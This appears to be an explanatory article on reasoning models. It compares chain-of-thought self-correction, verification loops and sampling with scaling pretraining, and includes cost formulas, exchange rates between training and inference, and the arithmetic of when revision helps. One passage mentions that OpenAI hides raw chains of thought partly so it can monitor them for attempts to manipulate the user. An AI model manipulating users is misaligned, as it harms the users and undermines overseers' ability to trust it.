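# Reasoning models that check and revise their own answers, compared with scaling pretraining

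## What is a reasoning model, and what does it do before it answers?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The chain of thought is often long. In it, the model may lay out a plan, try a calculation, reach an answer, then check its steps and change the answer. Until about 2024, language models improved mainly because developers trained larger models on more text. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to use the chain of thought well and from using more computation for each answer.

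In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains that "reasoning" in this field means that a model outputs intermediate text that works through a question step by step. He warns readers not to take the word literally, because it implies nothing about whether the process resembles human thought.

### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 runs. A model that writes out its steps gets many more runs to work out an answer than one that replies with only a number, and each intermediate result stays in the text where later runs can use it.

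Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making such a model. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but it tends to continue a user's text instead of replying to it. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

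Inference is the use of a finished model. The model's parameters no longer change, so it retains nothing from one user's request when it answers the next. The computing it uses at this stage is called inference-time compute. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter on post-training by Nathan Lambert, gives two ways to use more of it: generating a longer chain of thought or generating several responses. The chapter also compares how two DeepSeek models respond to the same request for a short poem about a goldfish. V3, a conventional model, writes the poem immediately. R1, a reasoning model, first writes a chain of thought several paragraphs long about goldfish bowls, possible verbs, the number of stanzas and the need to avoid clichés.

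### From a prompting trick to o1 and R1

The idea of making a model write out its steps predates reasoning models. In 2022, researchers showed that ordinary models did better on many problems when prompted to think step by step. Simon Willison suggests seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI released an early version of o1, called o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The new part was the training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, a conventional model, solved 12% of the problems on average (the post's appendix gives 9.3%), and o1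 solved 74% with one attempt at each. This measure is called pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right.

OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the amount of computing used, on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies that amount. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and when the trained model spent longer on each problem, so developers could improve accuracy without more training. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

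Four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-R1, which it described as performing on par with o1. It published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and sell them. Users could also read R1's chain of thought. *Reasoning Revealed*, a DeepLearning.AI article on an earlier preview of the model, singled out the visible reasoning steps as the difference from o1.

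DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the training, which OpenAI had not done. DeepSeek rewarded an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, for correct final answers in the required format, a method now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). R1-Zero was given no examples of self-checking, but as training went on, its responses grew longer and began to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. Over the course of training, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

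The paper illustrates this with an algebra problem in which R1-Zero squares an equation, rearranges it, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the first step. The passage became famous as an example of a model correcting itself, but the algebra before the interruption is correct, and the printed extract ends before any answer. The extract shows a model going back over its work, but other evidence is needed to determine whether doing so finds real mistakes.

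Other developers followed quickly. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, from companies and research groups including Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia. By July 2026, Raschka was describing reasoning as a standard part of new model releases. The option to turn reasoning off has begun to disappear from the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no such setting for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, although the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still have one.

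### Three ways to catch one mistake

People sometimes describe these models as searching over their own answers, which can mean three quite different procedures. A small invented problem shows how they differ. Suppose a jacket costs $80, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. The discount brings the price to $60 and the tax adds $6, so the customer pays $66. An easy mistake is to subtract the 10% from the 25%, treat the result as 15% off, and get $68.

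Suppose a reasoning model makes that mistake inside a single chain of thought. It writes that a 25% discount and a 10% tax come to 15% off, so the price is $68. It then writes, "Wait, the tax applies to the lower price," adds $6 to $60, and answers $66. The model generates all of this in one continuous stream of tokens, without help from an outside program. The wrong figure stays in the chain, and later tokens build on everything before them, including the error. Researchers use the term "reflection" for the part of a chain after the first candidate answer, which here begins right after $68. Judging that $68 is wrong is self-evaluation, and replacing it with $66 is revision.

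A verification-refinement loop spreads the same work over several calls to a model. The first call returns a complete answer, $68, with its working. A controlling program sends the problem and the answer to a verifier, which judges the answer. The verifier may be another model or the same model prompted to look for errors. For computer code, it is often an ordinary program that runs tests. In this example, the verifier reports that tax was calculated on $80 when the taxable price was $60. The program passes this criticism to the generator, the model that writes the answers, which returns a revised answer of $66. A second check finds no errors, and the program stops after four calls. Someone must decide in advance how many rounds to allow and what counts as passing.

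In parallel sampling, the program puts the question to the model five times, without asking it to criticise its answers. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the chains differ. Suppose they end in $66, $68, $66, $60 (this chain omits the tax) and $66. The program keeps the most common answer, $66. The error in the $68 chain is never repaired, and if three of the five chains had contained it, the program would have returned $68. A program can also give the candidates to a verifier and keep the one with the best score. A correct answer that appears only once can then be chosen, if the verifier scores it highest.

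Sampling many answers can improve a model that already checks its work within each chain of thought. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking a vote across 64 samples, and to 93% by ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function. Voting also raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%. The gain depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a 64-sample vote raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

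Generating a correct answer and selecting it from other candidates are separate problems, as OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics show. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further in programming and entered it under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours to solve six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and chose which to submit using public test cases, model-written test cases and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas random selection would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the model could write many good programs that the selection method had missed.

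Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of several attempts, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Both can be high even when the user receives a wrong answer.

### What the model has learned and what a program adds

A model learns through training to check its work and backtrack within a chain of thought. The loop and the sampling require a separate program that runs the model, and a developer can write one for any language model, including one without reasoning training. Both can still use training, since a learned scoring function ranked o1's thousand samples and a model can be trained to critique better.

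This distinction has become harder to draw as models have learned to use tools. OpenAI says in its guide to GPT-6 that GPT-6 Astra tends to test its code thoroughly before treating a task as complete, and that it may test more broadly than a small job requires. The model writes, tests and repairs its code within one task, without needing an outer program to prescribe the rounds. A single product can also combine all the forms by running several chains of reasoning in parallel, each revising itself as it goes.

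Outsiders can rarely tell which mixture they are getting. OpenAI's announcement of o1 mentions reinforcement learning but not the algorithm, the data or the size of the model. OpenAI also chose to show users a summary written by a model instead of the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage and partly because it hoped to monitor the chain for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. The company argued that monitoring would work only if it did not train the chain to follow its policies or to please anyone, and it did not want to show users a chain without that training.

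According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers who use the company's models through its programming interface can request a summary of the reasoning but still cannot read the reasoning itself, although they pay for every token of it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that its customers likewise see a summary or nothing and pay for the full text. Most detailed knowledge of what happens inside a chain of reasoning therefore comes from open models. Of the 26 reports in Lambert's list, 24 came with downloadable weights, but fewer than half came with all or most of the training data.

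### Reasoning effort as a setting

Most users encounter all this as a menu. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 family in mid-November. The family has two models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the one for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a subscriber mostly chooses how long the model should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the levels as follows.

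| Setting | Intended use | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Fast replies to everyday questions | All; free users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Medium | Standard thinking | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| High | Extended thinking | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Extra High | The longest thinking short of Pro | Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Pro | Difficult tasks and longer-running work | Pro, Business, Enterprise |

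As GPT-6.2 reaches each account, it runs the effort levels from Instant to Extra High. The Pro setting still runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so switching to Pro changes the model as well as the effort. Free users have a simpler option, called Think, for harder questions. Developers set the level in code, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the values for that model as low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

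Anthropic uses the same five names for the effort levels of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the default as high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. The company calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a customer cannot request exactly 5,000 tokens of thinking. At a given level, the model produces more working for a hard problem than for an easy one, and it may answer a simple factual question with none. Customers cannot switch thinking off in Opus 5.5, but even then Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will think on any particular request.

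The highest effort setting is seldom the recommended one. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises customers to start at high, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and warns that max costs more than xhigh, often for only a small improvement. Anthropic also tells Claude app users that higher effort takes longer and uses up their limits sooner. The same level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. This is true of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, so Anthropic asks developers to test the levels again.

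A setting can change more than the length of the chain of reasoning. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's summer 2026 family, uses about the same effort as Max but splits the work among four subagents, which are copies of the model that work at the same time. OpenAI's help page for the Pro setting in ChatGPT gives its purpose, plans and limits, but doesn't specify whether the extra time goes into one long chain, several parallel chains or rounds of criticism.

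## How does computing more per answer differ from scaling pretraining?

A higher effort setting lets a model generate more tokens for one request without changing its parameters. A developer who scales pretraining trains a new model with more parameters, on more text, or both. The developer pays for that training before anyone uses the model, and the new model tends to do better on almost everything.

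To some extent one kind of spending can replace the other. How far depends on what each of them buys.

### The pretraining scaling law

Researchers track pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with one formula:

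L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. These penalties shrink as N and D grow, but each doubling removes less than the one before. Enlarging the model alone eventually lowers the loss only a little, because the data penalty stays the same.

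A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training uses the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much compute. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs in total, or 6N per token, about three times as much as running the model.

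Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the split between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training compute budget. They found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should double both. For most large models of the time, developers had instead added parameters while keeping the training data at about 300 billion tokens.

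To test the prediction, the team trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a ratio that practitioners adopted as a rule of thumb. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needed less computing to run, since each token passed through a quarter as many parameters.

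The formula has no term for how long a model works on a question. It predicts loss averaged over all kinds of text, which is one reason the gains from pretraining are broad.

### One-off costs and running costs

If a training run costs $100 million and the finished model answers ten billion questions, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. At a hundred billion questions, it adds a tenth of a cent. The cost of longer thinking doesn't fall with volume, because the model has to generate the extra tokens for every answer. If each answer takes thirty times as many tokens, generating it costs about thirty times as much.

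The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the base models they were built on. Most of their gains came from chains of thought around 30 times longer. Ord adds that leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so multiplying the running cost mattered a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It agrees that inference is a per-use cost, but argues that the burden may not last because the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

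One advantage of computing more per answer is that people can choose which questions get the extra compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on the policy consequences, gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on an intuitive one. A developer can't target pretraining this way, because ten times more of it raises the cost of every answer, including answers to easy questions.

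Computing more per answer also shifts the choice of how much compute to use from the developer to the user. When progress came mainly from pretraining, everyone on a cheap subscription got much the same assistance, but now customers with more money can buy better answers from the same model. The extra compute also means the developer can serve fewer people at once. The chips that trained a model can later run a very large number of copies of it, but if each task takes 100 times more inference, they can handle only 1% as many tasks.

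### Knowledge in the weights and time on one problem

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by thinking longer if nothing in its training revealed it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, argue this formally for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could infer from the question or from general patterns. Extra computing by a fixed model only processes what the model already holds, so it can't add information about such a fact. The argument doesn't extend to a sum or a proof, where the question determines the answer and the difficulty is working it out.

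Researchers tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to search, and varied how long each model thought. For most of the models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

Wrong answers often became more common as models reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one example, the model's guess changed from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" as it invented supporting details.

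Thinking can still help with facts, because a model can store a fact and yet fail to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate failures of storage from failures of recall. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four ways without the passage, including questions that ran in the opposite direction from the source text.

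GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25–33% of them. In the study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. It seldom helped models get a fact right when the first test had found no trace of it. Larger models mainly stored more facts, and size alone did not necessarily make them better at recalling those facts.

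In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why step-by-step reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the tokens mean. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with no reasoning at all. On that test, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

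Real chains of thought did better than filler because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When it invented some of these facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly compared longer thinking with shorter thinking, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with none. Turning reasoning on helps a model recall what it learned in pretraining, but making the reasoning longer soon stops helping.

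Extra inference helps more when a model can derive an answer and something can check it. Forethought's essay lists certain kinds of mathematics and programming among the tasks that gain most, along with tasks that take people a long time.

### An exchange rate between size and thinking

On problems of that kind, a developer with a fixed amount of computing can choose between a larger model and a smaller one that computes longer per answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out this trade-off in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*.

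Pretraining a model with N parameters on D_pretrain tokens takes 6N·D_pretrain FLOPs, and generating D_inference tokens while it is in use takes another 2N·D_inference. A model M times larger, trained on the same text and generating the same number of tokens, needs M times as much compute for both training and inference.

Now suppose that the developer keeps the small model and spends the whole difference on inference. Training still costs 6N·D_pretrain. Out of the larger model's budget, this leaves

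2NM·D_inference + 6N(M − 1)·D_pretrain

Dividing by the small model's original inference cost, 2N·D_inference, gives the factor by which its inference can grow before it costs as much as the larger model:

M + 3(D_pretrain/D_inference)(M − 1)

The first M reflects that the small model uses 1/M as much compute per token as the larger one. The rest is the training compute saved, spread over all the tokens the model will ever generate. For a model 14 times larger, M = 14, and the result depends heavily on how much use the developer expects.

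| Inference tokens relative to pretraining tokens | Calculation | Inference the small model can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 + 3 × 10 × 13 | 404 times as much |
| 1 | 14 + 3 × 1 × 13 | 53 times as much |
| 10 | 14 + 3 × 0.1 × 13 | about 18 times as much |

A research team that will run a model only briefly can let a small one think for a very long time on each answer. For a popular product, the compute saved by training a smaller model is divided among so many answers that it adds almost nothing to each, and the factor by which the small model can extend its thinking falls towards 14. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports that, before reasoning models, OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year and a typical large model was trained on about 10 trillion. If a single model had generated all of that output, the factor would have been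 about 25 after one year of use.

Snell and colleagues then tested whether the small model could make good use of its allowance of inference compute. Their work appeared in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, and is now mainly of historical interest. They used a PaLM 2 model from Google and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and has to reason from it.

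Prompting ordinary models to revise their answers did not work well, so the team fine-tuned one version to revise and trained a verifier to score individual steps. They divided the problems into five difficulty levels, based on how often the base model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and picked the best way to use the computing at each level. Successive revisions worked best on easy problems, while a mix of revisions and fresh attempts often worked best on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the performance of parallel sampling with a verifier, using as little as a quarter of the computing.

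Snell and colleagues compared a small model given extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. They used inference loads of 0.16, 0.79 and 22 times the pretraining tokens, where the formula allows the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times its normal inference. Extra inference was generally the better use of computing on the three easier levels, and sometimes on the fourth, especially when the load was light. On the hardest problems it helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice. Heavy loads also favoured the larger model, though less so on easy problems.

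Some features of the set-up favoured the small model. The team did not count the 2,048 attempts used to judge each problem's difficulty towards its compute, and in this comparison they sorted the problems using the correct answers. The larger model received no extra inference. It had also trained on no more text than the small one. Starting from a small model with a good balance of size and training text, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would instead call for using 14 times the training compute on a model about 3.7 times larger, with about 3.7 times as much text.

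"Hard" here means hard for that PaLM 2 model, and current models can easily solve many of the same problems. A model gains from more attempts and revisions on problems it already solves some of the time, and this pattern has held up better than the particular scores.

### How much inference replaces ten times more training?

Snell's formula gives the compute each option requires but not how well it performs. To account for performance, researchers have to find pairs of systems that perform equally well and compare how much compute they use.

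*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much inference compute could be replaced by more training, before there were reasoning models to study. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. The game was Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks and varied the size of their searches on a 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions. With each tenfold increase in training, a network could reach the same playing strength with about 15 times less search, down to a minimum of one position.

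Jones had expected compute used during play to improve play much more than the same amount used in training, and was surprised at how easily one could substitute for the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Hex is very different from language. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson gathered estimates for several techniques, most of which apply to language models, and Epoch AI reproduces their table. The version below converts its orders of magnitude into multiples, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

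| Technique | Greatest change in training | Matching change in inference | Inference per tenfold of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero | 40 times | 40 times | 10 times |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times | 4 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 10 times | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 28 times |
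| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

They had no estimate for chains of thought. Their rule of thumb was that a technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. The trade can go furthest when answers take little compute to check, because a program can keep generating them until one passes, but this case also has the worst exchange rate in the table.

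Ord attributes to Jones and to Epoch AI the estimate that 1,000 times more inference matches about 100 times more training. That figure is loosely rounded. Under Jones's result, matching 100 times more training takes 225 times more inference. The row for answers that take a lot of effort to check would give about 800, but only if the trade-off continued beyond the tenfold range that the row covers. The Forethought essay's own rule, that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, gives about 720. None of these estimates is precise enough to support a plan, but in all of them, matching a given increase in training takes a larger increase in inference.

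A more recent estimate, from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), is based on benchmark runs by actual reasoning models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the hard science test, the leading models trained with about 10^24 FLOPs used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 10^25 used 111,300. The post puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but its own token counts give about 14 times, very close to the figure for Hex.

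The comparison is rough because the models differ in age and training methods as well as in training compute, and because the post's figures are in tokens, not FLOPs. A model with less training is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes less compute to generate, and the ratio in FLOPs is probably lower.

All these rates have limits. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that trading between training compute and inference compute works over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, before returns diminish in either direction. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance plateaued in every period of model releases, although newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching the plateau. A weak model therefore can't reach every level of performance just by using more tokens.

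### Choosing a model for the way people will use it

Even a rough exchange rate between training and inference affects how a developer should divide computing between them. In an example from Epoch AI, a laboratory uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If a tenfold increase in one can make up for a tenfold cut in the other, the laboratory can raise training to 10 and cut inference to 10. Its users notice no difference, and the total falls from 101 to 20. In general, the total is lowest when training and inference use similar amounts. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, the best share for training is still only 58%.

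The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but does not account for what the model will cost to run. Developers who expect heavy use therefore "overtrain", which means training a smaller model than the rule recommends on more text. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, or 14 times the rule of thumb. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla recommendation by about half every 15 months.

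The usual argument for overtraining assumes one pass per question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what a developer should do when planning to sample several answers per question. Their method jointly chooses the model's size N, its training tokens D and the number of samples k, while keeping training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk) each within a set limit. A model half the size can therefore generate twice as many samples for the same inference compute.

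The simpler of the two versions adds a fourth term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla formula. It computes the loss from pass@k, and the new term shrinks as k grows. The other version predicts pass@k directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. Both were fitted to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. Both recommended much smaller models and much more data than Chinchilla's rule does.

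They also checked the recommendation on real models, using eight simple tests. The training budget was 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, enough to train a 37-million-parameter model on about 115 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. The inference budget was 2 billion FLOPs, enough for about 27 attempts by that model or about one attempt by a 901-million-parameter model. Some pass@k results follow, with the size of the winning model in each group.

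| Test | Best overtrained model | Best model by Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Commonsense cause and effect | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
| SciQ (science questions), after fine-tuning on answers | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |

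The overtrained models did better on all eight tests. On the three tests that came with training sets, they also did better after fine-tuning, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. Earlier research had found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which would explain the drop.

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, which a program can come close to for arithmetic or code. The knowledge result is harder to use because the 84-million-parameter model had about 12 guesses at each fact, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which guess is right. The models are also tiny by current standards, with scores below 2% on three of the tests before fine-tuning. Roberts and colleagues forecast that the advice will hold for training runs of up to 10^25 FLOPs, but they haven't yet trained large models to test this. They also studied only independent attempts, not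 long chains of thought in which a model revises its own work.

*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) gives seemingly opposite advice, proposing to stop training early and make up for the lost performance with more samples. On a test of short programming problems, an early version of a model with 1.1 billion parameters matched the finished version with 92% less training compute. The early version had eight attempts at each problem, again with a perfect checker, while the finished version had one.

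Roberts and colleagues fix the training budget and choose the size of the model, whereas Amer and colleagues fix the size and cut the budget. Cutting the budget saves compute overall only if the model is used modestly. If stopping early saves 60% of training compute and sampling multiplies the compute per answer by eight, then by Amer and colleagues' break-even formula the saving is gone once the model has processed about half as many tokens in use as the full training run would have contained. The formula assumes that a token takes six times as much compute in training as in use. With the usual factor of three, the limit falls to about a quarter.

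Pretraining and computing more per answer compete for the same budget, but they also affect each other. The number of attempts a developer plans for changes which model is best to pretrain, and the model determines how much each extra token of thinking achieves. Ruiloba Portilla shows the second effect by comparing gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

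## When can checking its own answer make a model more accurate?

Checking its own answers makes a model more accurate if it corrects more wrong answers than it replaces right answers with wrong ones. When it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the user has paid for extra tokens and got a worse result.

### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

Let p be the share of questions that a model gets right at first. Let r be the share of its wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of its right answers that revision spoils. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so

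change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

This is positive only when p is below r/(r + d). Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. The break-even point is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. The results for 1,000 questions at three levels of initial accuracy are as follows.

| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
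| 60% | 80 of 400 | 30 of 600 | +5 points |
| 80% | 40 of 200 | 40 of 800 | none |
| 90% | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −2.5 points |

The model is equally good at revising in all three rows. At 90% initial accuracy, it has few mistakes to fix and could change many right answers to wrong ones.

Whether revision helps a model depends partly on how accurate it was to begin with. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open models answered questions and then revised their answers without new information. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong.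 But its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89.3%, with far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. To break even, it could have made no more than 4.2% of its right answers wrong.

The formula takes r and d as given, but they probably change as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to repair, because more of them come from misreading the problem and fewer from slips in arithmetic. On 500 multi-step school problems, DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and repaired 5 of them, or 17%. GPT-3.5 repaired 27% of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku 29% of its 148. DeepSeek-Chat's lower rate could easily be due to chance, since it is based on only 30 errors.

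Li's data give better support for treating detection and repair as separate skills. When asked whether its wrong solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 rejected 82% of them and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet the two models repaired similar shares. Li ran these tests only on wrong solutions, so they don't measure how often either model would have rejected a right one. A model that rejected every solution would have a perfect detection rate on these tests even though its d would be very poor.

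### Choosing among several answers

In parallel sampling, a correct answer must appear among the candidates and the program must pick it, so

accuracy = coverage × chance of picking a right answer when one is there

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, set out this formula alongside the one for revision.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 samples per question. At least one sample was right in 87.7% of cases, and the majority vote was right in 78.4%, so the vote picked a right answer about 89% of the time when one was present. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was among the samples 43% of the time, and even a perfect judge choosing among the samples could not have corrected the other 57%.

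More samples raise coverage but may not help the program choose the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Sixteen samples will include the right answer with a probability of 99.7%. But the more samples the program counts, the more likely the vote is to pick the wrong answer, so on this question voting does worse than taking a single sample. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes coverage and voting as having different ceilings. What the model can produce at all limits coverage, while voting depends on whether the model's most common answer is right. The experiments in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fit this account. Coverage came close to 100% as the number of samples grew, while the accuracy of voting and learned scoring models levelled off before 100 samples.

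A reliable outside check, such as a proof checker, lets a model use nearly all of its coverage, but few tasks have one. Even software tests are only a partial check, since a faulty program can pass them all.

### The generation-verification gap

Without an outside check, the model has to judge its own answers. The usual explanation for how this can improve accuracy is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it, so a model may recognize that its answer is wrong even though it didn't give the right one at first. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

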